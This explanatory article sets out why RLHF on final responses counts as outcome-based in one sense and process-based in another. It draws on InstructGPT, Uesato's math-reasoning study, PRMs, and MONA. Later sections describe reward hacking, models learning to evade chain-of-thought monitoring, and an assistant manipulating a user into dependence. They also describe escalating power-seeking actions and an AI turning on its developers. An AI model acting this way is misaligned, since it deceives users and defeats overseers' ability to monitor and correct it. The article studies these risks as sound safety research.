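# Why RLHF on final responses is called both outcome-based and process-based

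## How is a language model trained on ratings of its finished responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. People read finished responses and choose between them. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions are then used as scores to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way. In current models, RLHF is one part of a longer series of training stages, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

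Researchers give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on final responses two opposite labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, classifies it as outcome supervision because the learner gets a signal only for complete attempts. Writers on AI safety use "process-based" for training that, as *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes it, never passes a training signal through real-world actions and their consequences. RLHF on a single chat answer fits that description too. Both labels accurately describe the same procedure, which this section explains in more detail.

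Suppose that a person who has been tired for weeks asks a chat assistant whether to take iron supplements. (The answers and scores in this example are inventions, and none of it is medical advice.)

### From comparisons to a reward model

After its first training, on web text, a language model only continues whatever text it gets. When Lambert gave a large Llama model the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then went on to plant-variety treaties and the calendar for 2009. RLHF therefore starts from a model that can already answer questions. Most later work builds on the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They had contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The training set for this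 stage covered about 13,000 prompts.

The model then gets feedback on its responses. Given a prompt, x, it produces a response, y, made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so the same prompt can yield quite different responses. Suppose response A to the iron question suggests a blood test before any tablets and explains why, while response B recommends a daily tablet and wishes the person well. A rater reads both and prefers A. The rater doesn't have to give a score, correction, or reason.

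Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. About 40 contractors did this work, and the rankings used to train the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts.

Comparisons can't train the language model directly in this recipe, since it will go on to write new responses that nobody has compared. The team therefore fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues made theirs out of a language model: they removed the last layer, the one that turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token, and trained what remained to output a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

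P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.6. The formula converts the gap of 1.4 into a probability of about 0.80 that a rater would pick A. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. The rater chose A, so the loss is −ln 0.80, about 0.22, and the scores need only a small correction. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.62, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other much harder. Only the gap matters, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, so adding ten to both scores would not change the predicted probability.

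The reward model never fits the labelers' choices very closely, because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of the labelers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time. A score of 2.0 estimates how readers would tend to choose and doesn't measure whether the response is correct about iron.

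### Raising the predicted score

The reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In this stage, the language model (the "policy") writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains how much each update changes the policy. A team can then collect comparisons of the new model's responses and repeat the process, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

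Left alone, this tends to go wrong. The reward model is a stand-in for the raters, and a policy that trains against it for long enough drifts towards text that scores well and that people don't actually like. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early version of the recipe, already contained the usual remedy, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the penalty, the quantity that training tries to raise is, on average over prompts and responses:

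r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current model's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using β = 0.05. At that value, if training has made response A a thousand times more probable, the penalty is about 0.35, and the score falls from 2.0 to 1.65.

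Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the raters' comparisons. Raters still compare finished responses.

### One action or two hundred

Reinforcement learning trains a learner by rewarding its actions, but it isn't obvious what counts as an action when a language model writes a response. In a classic practice problem, a learner balances a pole on a moving cart by repeatedly pushing the cart left or right. It gets a point for each moment the pole stays up and faces a new situation after every push. An episode is the whole stretch over which these rewards add up. In standard RLHF, Lambert writes, one prompt and one response make a complete episode. The response doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset, and the model usually gets a single reward for the whole response.

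One way to describe this training is to treat the entire response as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. The environment presents a customer's prompt, receives a response, gives a reward and ends the episode. According to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), most classical RLHF work has this form.

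Alternatively, each token can count as an action. The situation is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the model chooses which token to add. *From r to Q* (2024) formalizes this version. If the answer about iron is 200 tokens long, it counts as one action in the bandit description and 200 in the token description.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the two views side by side, but some researchers favor one. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the bandit view ignores that a language model writes token by token, and argues for rewards on individual tokens. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues, in effect, that the steps in between don't need to be modeled. The effect of pushing a cart depends on physics, whereas adding a token to a text always makes it one token longer, with no uncertainty about the result, so writing the whole response reduces to a single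 choice followed by a single reward.

The token description raises the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions a reward should reinforce. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes the usual method, in which only the last token receives the score, while every token receives its own share of the drift penalty. The algorithm reinforces each token according to all the reward from that point on, so the score also counts towards earlier tokens. Many reinforcement-learning problems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but RLHF implementations usually set that factor to 1, which leaves the rewards unchanged. Leaving the penalty aside, the first of the 200 tokens then gets credit for the full 2.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would get about 0.27.

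In the simplest algorithm the two descriptions even lead to the same update. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

ln π(y | x) = ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the simplest training method multiplies every token's update by the same score. PPO also trains a value function, which estimates partway through a response what the final score will be, and it gives extra credit to tokens that raise the estimate. PPO can therefore treat the tokens of one response differently, but those differences come from the algorithm's own estimates, since raters don't judge individual tokens.

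A "step" is a part of an episode that counts as one action, but researchers divide episodes differently. In work on mathematical reasoning, a step is usually a line of the working. Other researchers define a step as everything the model writes before its environment replies. By that definition, the whole answer about iron is one step.

### What the rater sees

The rater who preferred A had only the question, the two answers, the company's instructions for raters and their own knowledge, which may or may not have included anything about anaemia. The rater did not see whether the tired person bought tablets, went for the blood test or ignored the advice, and could not have seen whether the tiredness went away. If iron takes months to make a difference, the reward model and even the language model may be finished before anyone could know whether it helped.

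The rater is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had to infer what the prompt's author wanted from the prompt alone and could get it wrong. Earlier in the project, they had also asked labelers to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped this question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", which is hard to judge from the text alone. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

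*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that the usefulness of an answer often depends on what the user later does with it, so a rater who judges on the spot has to predict how useful it will be. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between human approval, from which the reward model learns, and how desirable the response really is. Approval here is a judge's opinion of an action, formed before its consequences are known. The reward model has no more information about those consequences than the rater does, since its input, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) notes, is text that a model has produced.

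A company could instead wait half a year, ask people who had received each kind of answer how they felt, and only then have a rater compare the two. The Bradley-Terry formula and the reinforcement learning would not need to change, but the scores might be very different because the rater would be choosing on different grounds.

### The two labels

Outcome-based supervision scores behaviour by its results, while process-based supervision scores it by how the model went about the task. Both definitions can be read in two ways, as the iron question shows. The "outcome" may be the episode's final output, here the finished answer, or it may be what happens after someone uses that output, here whether the person feels less tired. The "process" may be the reasoning inside the answer, with each part scored separately. It may also be the act of giving that answer to a tired person who asks about iron,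 which an overseer judges before anyone has acted on the answer.

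## In what sense is this training outcome-based?

Researchers who call RLHF outcome-based use "outcome" to mean the episode's final output. They usually choose this label because the whole output, such as the answer about iron tablets, gets a single score, with no separate scores for the sentences in it.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* defines the difference by what a record of one attempt contains. With s for a situation, a for an action and H for the number of steps, the records look like this:

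outcome supervision: (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R)

process supervision: (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

Outcome supervision gives the learner the total reward R, but not the individual rewards r that add up to it. RLHF replaces R with a comparison between two complete attempts.

Other recent papers use the word the same way. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of outcome feedback: human preferences over a language model's entire outputs, and clinical trials, where doctors can observe a patient's outcome only after the full treatment. The paper's mathematics covers both cases, even though a patient's health is an outcome in the world and a model's output is a piece of text, because it requires only a single number at the end. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) states that most reinforcement-learning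 approaches to reasoning tasks, "including RLHF, rely solely on outcome-level rewards".

### Right answers from wrong working

The terms "outcome-based" and "process-based" became established in work on school mathematics, where a solution divides into lines of working and a final answer. The terms had already appeared in blog posts when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which they believed was the first experimental paper on the distinction. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. A program can check these answers by matching characters, but a person has to check the working. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on about 7,100 of the problems and tested it on another 1,319.

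"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" compares the two kinds of training. In outcome-based training, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. It was then trained to reproduce the solutions that ended in the right number, regardless of the working, and the cycle was repeated. In process-based training, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people, so every line of working was a target. The outcome-based method needed one to four tokens of human label per question, while imitation needed hundreds.

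The two models were nearly equal on final answers. When scored on its most common answer among 96 attempts, the outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, and the imitator got 22.3% wrong. Annotators then checked the working in solutions that had reached the right answer, using 200 problems for each model. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of these solutions from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator.

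One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", added that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two and answered 12. The answer is right, so the solution would pass the check and the model would train on it, nonsense included. (Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it was bad.)

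The figures for reasoning errors are much less firm than those for answers. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the rates fall to 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the imitator. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-trained model does worse either way, but the ranges overlap heavily. The models also differ in the source of their training text, since the imitator learned from human writing and the outcome-trained model learned from its own. A cleaner test started with the imitator and added training on final answers. Final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while reasoning error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

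### What reward models learn from final answers

Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model, whose names are still used. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from solutions in which every step is labelled correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from human judgements of the steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the team had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

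Across all steps, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. If a solution has two correct lines and then a mistake that ruins the answer, the final-answer label marks all three lines incorrect. Nothing in the first two lines reveals the mistake, so "correct" is a sensible prediction for them. This may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the team found similar results for the last step alone. They suspect that a model can recognise sound steps more easily than it can work out the answer.

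When the outcome-trained model learned from the ORM's scores instead of from a check of the final answer alone, its reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (In both cases an ORM also helped to choose among 96 solutions at test time, which is why the first figure is lower than 19.8%.) In the PRM version of the training, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked the best, and the model continued from there, so each step was its own episode. Training the imitator this way brought reasoning error to 3.8%. Training it with an ORM instead gave 3.4%, effectively a tie given how much the raters disagreed.

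The reward model therefore learned a good deal about the working from final-answer labels, at least in arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because wrong working in mathematics seldom leads to the right number, so checking the answer also indirectly checks the working. Where the score is a user's reported satisfaction, a model may be able to raise it by manipulating the user. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, as in chip design, where engineers can measure power consumption and area without understanding how a layout came about. A rater's preference between two answers about iron is not a reliable and complete measure.

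Lightman and colleagues continued this work on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people check each reasoning step in a model's solutions, then used those judgements to train a verifier, a reward model for picking out correct solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the step labels improved performance by about 8% compared with final-answer labels.

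Much of the later progress nevertheless came from checking final answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, as a core driver of progress in large reasoning models. Palandye and colleagues observe that recent studies of this method base the reward almost exclusively on the final answer.

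### Which steps get the credit

The episode sense of "outcome" concerns how credit is assigned, because a single score doesn't show which part of a response earned it. Suppose that response A, which recommends a blood test, also contains a false sentence about how the body absorbs iron, and the rater prefers A anyway. The simplest algorithm then makes the false sentence more probable along with the good advice. Training may still remove the error if raters notice it, because responses with the false sentence will lose slightly more often than responses without it, but this takes many comparisons.

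Agrawal and colleagues study the same issue in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every token of a solution gets the same reinforcement. They argue that the check on the answer is trustworthy but can't separate the steps that produced the answer from incidental or spurious ones.

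GRPO has a further difficulty with problems that are too hard. If every solution in the group fails, none of them is above average and the reward teaches nothing. With a probability p of success on each of G tries, the chance that all the tries get the same result is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a problem with p = 0.05 and eight tries, this comes to about 66%. On one difficult set of problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward for 82.9% of the problems before training and for 78.2% after a full pass through the data. RLHF mostly avoids this difficulty because a preference reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score.

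PRMs can assign credit by rewarding each step, but they make mistakes too. When Agrawal and colleagues trained directly on combined PRM scores, the scores rose while performance on the answer check stayed flat. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns high reward but that the designers would not want if they understood it. On harder problems, the PRM also gave low scores to many correct solutions. Their proposed method therefore uses the answer check when some tries succeed and others fail, and uses the PRM only when every try has failed.

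### How much harder is it to learn from totals?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under certain conditions, a learner that gets one number per attempt needs only modestly more attempts than one that gets a number for every step.

If each of twenty switches adds a fixed amount to an electricity bill when it is up, someone who records the total bill for many random settings can use ordinary regression to work out what each switch costs, without seeing an itemised bill. The proof similarly fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

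The danger is that the fitted rewards may be accurate only for the sort of behaviour in the data, while training leads the policy to behave differently. Theorists measure this mismatch by asking how much more often the new policy does something than the policy that produced the data. Suppose the data came from setting every switch by a coin toss, and the new policy puts all twenty up. It produces that complete pattern about a million times as often as the coin tosses did. For each single switch, though, the ratio is only two, since the coin already put it up half the time. The theorem shows that the ratio for single choices is the one that matters. The error from having only totals is at most of the order of

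H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

Here C is the largest ratio for any single choice in a given situation, N is the number of candidate reward functions, n is the number of recorded attempts, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Learning from totals may take more data than learning from step rewards, but the extra data needed grows only as a power of the number of steps, H. The result extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons, as in RLHF.

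The guarantee is weaker for text than for switches. The situation before each token includes every earlier token, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. A single choice near the end of a response, taken together with its situation, is therefore almost the whole response, and C becomes as large as the ratio for complete attempts. Standard guarantees for step rewards depend on the same ratio, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but both guarantees are weak.

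That theorem takes the data as given. Chen and colleagues study the case where the learner has to collect its own data by trying actions. They first assume bounded coverability, which means roughly that a single distribution of data could cover every situation and action that the policies under consideration might reach. The learner again does almost as well with outcome rewards as with step rewards, needing at most about H times as many episodes as a standard algorithm needs with step rewards.

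They then drop this assumption and suppose only that the rewards have a simple mathematical form with d dimensions. They construct a family of two-step problems in which existing algorithms come within ε of the best policy after about d²/ε² episodes if they receive a reward for each step. If only the total reward is given, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

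The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Total rewards are nearly as good as step rewards when the data cover, or could cover, whatever the policies might do, but they can be exponentially worse when the only assumption is about the form of the reward function.

The nonsense about face masks remains a problem despite these results. The theorems compare two ways of observing the same rewards, which add up to the total. In the word problems, the answer check and the human step labels reward different things, since a solution with an absurd line can still pass the answer check. Even a learner that always passed that check could keep writing absurd lines.

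### A rater also reads the working

The label "outcome-based" fits RLHF less well if it describes what a score depends on. A program that checks only the final answer gives the face-mask solution full marks. A rater who compares it with an error-free solution will see the statement that there are two days in a day, and will probably prefer the other solution. The rater's single choice then reflects the working, even though no line gets its own score.

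Definitions differ on whether RLHF on final responses counts as outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues write that outcome-based approaches supervise the final result and process-based approaches supervise each step of the reasoning. A preference between two complete solutions doesn't quite do either. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* uses a broader definition, which allows the single reward to depend on the "overall quality" of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. On that definition only the number and timing of the scores matter, so RLHF is plainly outcome-based. A rater who has read the reasoning still gives some guidance about it, though without showing where the fault lies. Palandye and colleagues' claim that outcome-level reward gives "no guidance about the internal reasoning process" is therefore too strong for RLHF, though it fits a reward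 that only checks the answer.

Lambert keeps the reward model of ordinary RLHF apart from both kinds that Uesato and colleagues trained:

| Reward model | What it learns from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (standard RLHF) | Comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt | One score for the whole response |
| Outcome (ORM) | Separate solutions with a label for a right or wrong answer | A probability, at every token, that the answer is correct |
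| Process (PRM) | Labels for individual reasoning steps | A score at the end of each step |

Despite its name, the outcome reward model produces the finest-grained output of the three. Its training labels all come from the final answer, which Lambert takes to mean that training doesn't capture reasoning errors. But the 85% agreement found by Uesato and colleagues shows that such a model can still detect them. Lambert calls outcome reward models a fairly niche area and notes that people use the term loosely, sometimes for any model that predicts whether a response is correct. Even a model trained to compare right and wrong answers in pairs is technically a preference model. RLHF can therefore rely on outcome-level rewards without using an outcome reward model.

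The term "process reward" is just as ambiguous. Palandye and colleagues check the calculations in each step of a solution against a reference, then combine the results into one number, the share of steps that are correct. They call this a process reward because it measures the steps. But if the learner receives only that number, it would count as outcome supervision under the definition by records.

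### When the reasoning is hidden

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they reply, and a rater may see only the reply. Suppose the assistant writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about iron and then the same 200-token answer as before. The rater compares only the visible answers, but if the whole text belongs to the episode, the score reinforces all 2,200 tokens. The visible answer is then the outcome of the reasoning, as the number 12 was the outcome of the lines about face masks. If the model reached the advice about a blood test through muddled reasoning, the rater could not tell.

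The label "outcome-based" fits better when the model's reasoning is hidden from the rater. In an ordinary chat model, the rater reads all the text that the score reinforces. When reasoning is hidden, the final response is only the last part of a longer trace, and the score reinforces the whole trace even though the rater hasn't read most of it.

Developers have a reason to leave this reasoning unscored. People can read a model's chain of thought to look for signs of misbehaviour, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this opportunity may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. If graders scored the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looks good to them, and people monitoring it might learn less.

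In 2022, Uesato and colleagues argued that supervising each reasoning step may make a model easier to understand, because it selects for steps that people can follow. They also cautioned that written reasoning may not match the computation inside the network, particularly where deception is possible. In that case, step-by-step supervision could make the text tidier without changing how the model arrives at its answers.

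OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines, and this one is a recommendation, not evidence that graders never see the reasoning.

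OpenAI has reported that graders accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's account and mostly agreed with its analysis (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). Whether training rewards a reasoning model only for its final reply therefore depends on what the graders were shown in that run.

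## In what sense is the same training process-based?

Researchers who worry about what AI systems might do in the world use "process-based" in another sense. They call training process-based if a judge decides whether an action looks right before anyone carries it out, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. Whether the judge scores each line separately, or reads the working at all, matters much less to them. The rater who prefers the blood test to the daily tablet judges in this way, without knowing how the tired person's health turns out.

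### From approval to process

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which take the action their overseer would approve of most. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to bring about its goal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) cites the proposal as an earlier attempt, with a similar aim to its own, to train agents without outcome-based signals.

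Uesato and colleagues cite a 2022 essay for the terms "process-based" and "outcome-based". It was written by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Stuhlmüller and Byun say almost none of their ideas are new and mainly credit Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. The engineers' confidence came from reasoning about the parts and the plan, not from watching similar telescopes succeed.

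They want to train AI systems on the same kind of reasoning, partly because results are often unavailable. For example, nobody can wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast. They also expect that a capable system rewarded for measured results will eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took up the idea in an essay on how developers might align very powerful AI if it came soon. He too got it mainly from Christiano. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls that it took him many hours and a 7,000-word exchange of comments to understand what Karnofsky meant. Byrnes had assumed that the method must limit how much thinking the AI does out of sight, but Karnofsky's version has no such limit. The AI thinks about what to do next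 for up to some maximum time, does it, and repeats. The safety comes from a rule that no training signal may pass through a period in which real-world actions happen and their consequences unfold.

### Think, propose, judge, update

Byrnes turns the rule into a procedure. Suppose an AI is working on a cheaper lidar, the laser range-finder that some cars use. It thinks in isolation: it can't send data to the internet or talk to anyone, though it may read a stored copy of the web. When it needs something it can't do in isolation, it proposes a step. The step can be a suggestion for people to carry out, or an exact command that a simple program could execute at once, such as an email and the address to send it to.

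The AI carries out most of its proposals. For a small fraction, people halt the process and judge how reasonable the proposal looks without carrying it out. They might run the same stretch of thinking several times and compare the resulting proposals. Their judgement is the only training signal, and the update applies only to what the AI did since the previous step ended. Everything earlier is treated as fixed, including the emails the AI has already sent and the replies to them. The AI can take a reply into account in its next proposal, but the reply never reinforces the email that prompted it.

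Training can be process-based in Karnofsky's sense even if nobody observes the AI's thinking. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that brainstorms unobserved for five hours and then proposes an email. The training still counts as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours.

Byrnes illustrates the odd incentives that result by imagining an employee who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before it goes out, and that the boss will then read it and judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. The world doesn't end, the email goes out, and the employee believes the same about the next one. Even lazy employees in real life care at least a little about next week's meeting, but this one cares about consequences only insofar as the boss foresees them.

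### Does RLHF on a single response qualify?

A chat model without tools works in isolation by default. While it writes its 200 tokens about iron, it can't look anything up or contact anyone, and the text has no effect until somebody reads it. The finished answer suggests that a person do something in the world, in this case get a blood test, which is a kind of proposal that Byrnes allows.

The rater judges this proposal without anyone carrying it out, by comparing it with an alternative, much as Byrnes suggests. Some of the text that raters see may already have reached customers, but that would matter only if the raters also learned what the customers did with it. The reward model's scores are based on the raters' opinions, so they add no information about consequences either. RLHF also uses a training signal that Byrnes doesn't permit, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That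 penalty depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to a text, so outside events can't change it.

RLHF follows the rule about updates even though the score counts towards every token, because the rule forbids only signals that cross a real-world action. The model writes all 200 tokens in one isolated stretch, and no real-world action, such as someone taking a tablet, happens between the first token and the last. The update also treats the prompt as fixed.

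The training would no longer be process-based in this sense if the company had its raters see six months of results before choosing between answers. An answer could then earn reward through its effect on what people did, such as seeing a doctor or buying tablets.

RLHF on single responses therefore qualifies as process-based, but rather trivially. Byrnes wrote his procedure for projects with many steps, where the difficulty is to keep the result of one step from rewarding an earlier one. That difficulty does not arise when an episode contains a single response, because there is no earlier step to reward.

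### Why a one-step episode has no future to optimise

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind express the idea mathematically in a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Training is short-sighted because it optimizes each step only for that step's own reward, but the reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy chooses, in each situation s_i, the action a with the largest value of

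r(s_i, a) + E[ γ · r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² · r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + … + γ^(T−i) · r(s_T, a_T) ]

The term before the plus sign is the reward for the present action. E[…] is the average, over everything that might happen next, of the rewards for the rest of the episode, which ends at step T, and γ is the discount factor. Short-sighted training drops the whole bracket and keeps only

r(s_i, a)

This is equivalent, as Farquhar and colleagues note, to setting γ to 0 or to an effective horizon of one step.

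RLHF on a single response already has that horizon. Each episode has one prompt, x, and one response, y, so T = 1. The bracket holds the rewards from step 2 onward, and there is no step 2, so it equals zero. Both formulas then reduce to r(x, y), which means ordinary reinforcement learning and short-sighted training have the same objective. The drift penalty changes the value of r but adds no later step.

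A two-step example, again with invented scores, shows what the bracket does when it isn't empty. An assistant answers the tired person today and again next month, and the person rates both answers. Today the assistant can give plain advice, which scores 2.0, or advice that also encourages the person to trust the assistant over any doctor, which scores 1.5. If it gives plain advice, the person checks next month's answer with a doctor, finds fault with it, and rates it 1.0. If it encourages that trust, the person accepts whatever it writes next month and rates the answer 3.0.

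| Today's answer | Rating today | Rating next month | Ordinary RL (γ = 1) | Short-sighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Advice that builds dependence | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the advice that builds dependence, while short-sighted training favours the plain advice. Moderate discounting doesn't solve the problem, because building dependence still yields a higher discounted return for any γ above 0.25.

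All of this depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step where a reward arrives or where the environment responds in a way that the policy could take into account, and they give a single turn of dialogue as a natural size. The whole answer about iron is then one step. If each token were a step, RLHF would be far from short-sighted, because the score arrives at the last token and training credits it all the way back. Short-sighted training on tokens would leave the first 199 with no share in the score. (The tokens' separate shares of the drift penalty add up to the single penalty for the whole response, so they are a matter of bookkeeping.)

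### Foresight without observed results

Short-sighted training can still produce a model that acts with the future in view, provided that the judge looks ahead. Farquhar and colleagues split the reward for a step into what the action achieves at once, r^I, and the overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects, r^A:

r_MONA = r^I + r^A

A rater who prefers the blood test is making such an estimate, because the reasons for preferring it concern what happens weeks or months later. The rating doesn't separate the two parts, but the method doesn't require it to. Farquhar and colleagues used a single combined score in their experiments with language models, and they list human preferences and reward models among the ways to supply approval.

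They also prove that a perfect forecast would compensate for the short-sightedness. If r^A equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, then the action that maximises r^I + r^A is the one that policy would take. No real overseer knows that reward, and in the case of the dependent user, nobody should want to use a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast of next month's rating is 3.0 after the advice that builds dependence and 1.0 after the plain advice. Adding these forecasts to today's ratings gives the earlier totals of 4.5 and 3.0, which restores the incentive to build dependence that short-sighted training was supposed to remove.

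Approval therefore has to express whether the overseer thinks the future looks good, which may differ from how much reward it will bring. Farquhar and colleagues warn against delegating the forecast to a prediction market, because traders may correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that an unintended trick produces it. At the extreme, an overseer could let the episode play out in the world and use the total reward observed as approval, which would make MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out by requiring that approval not depend on direct observation of an action's consequences. Raters in standard RLHF meet this requirement because nobody tells them what a response led to.

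### The argument about tampering

The dependent user is a version of a case that Uesato and colleagues discuss near the end of their paper on word problems. Their concern is tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it receives. An assistant trained for a user's total satisfaction over many interactions may nudge the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose instead that the user evaluates each action separately and training credits each evaluation only to that action. The assistant could still change what the user wants, but the higher ratings that followed would not reinforce the action that caused them.

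Developers could also watch for tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering that somebody detects, and a slow shift in a user's preferences seems hard to measure. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post about MONA, likewise assume that people won't be able to tell when an AI system does something bad. Changing which rewards count towards an action doesn't require anyone to catch the bad behaviour.

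Byrnes has in mind a more alarming version of the same process. An AI takes a slightly manipulative or power-seeking action during a project, nobody notices, the project goes better, and training reinforces the action. Over many rounds, the actions become bolder and harder to spot. If reward doesn't depend on the project's results, an action can't earn reward by helping the project, so this escalation doesn't start. Byrnes agrees that the method solves this problem. He sets aside a harder one, in which an AI behaves well throughout training and then turns on its developers to pursue a long-term goal it acquired along the way.

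Two papers from 2020 formalize the tampering argument. One proposes decoupled approval, in which the agent gets feedback on an action that it selects separately from the one it carries out. Carrying out an action then can't directly improve that action's rating. Uesato and colleagues consider such algorithms a "particularly pure version" of process-based feedback. Farquhar and colleagues regard the approach as similar to theirs, but with stronger assumptions.

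The MONA paper's proof uses a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal chain runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training credits to the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each situation affects the next, so chains run from an action through all the later situations to the last reward, and the agent has an incentive to control everything along the way. Under MONA, training doesn't credit later rewards to the present action. The remaining chains run from the action, through the situation it immediately produces, to the action's own immediate reward and approval. When the episode is a single response, ordinary reinforcement learning has no later situations either, so RLHF leaves the same incentives as MONA. These include an incentive to influence the rater's opinion of the response.

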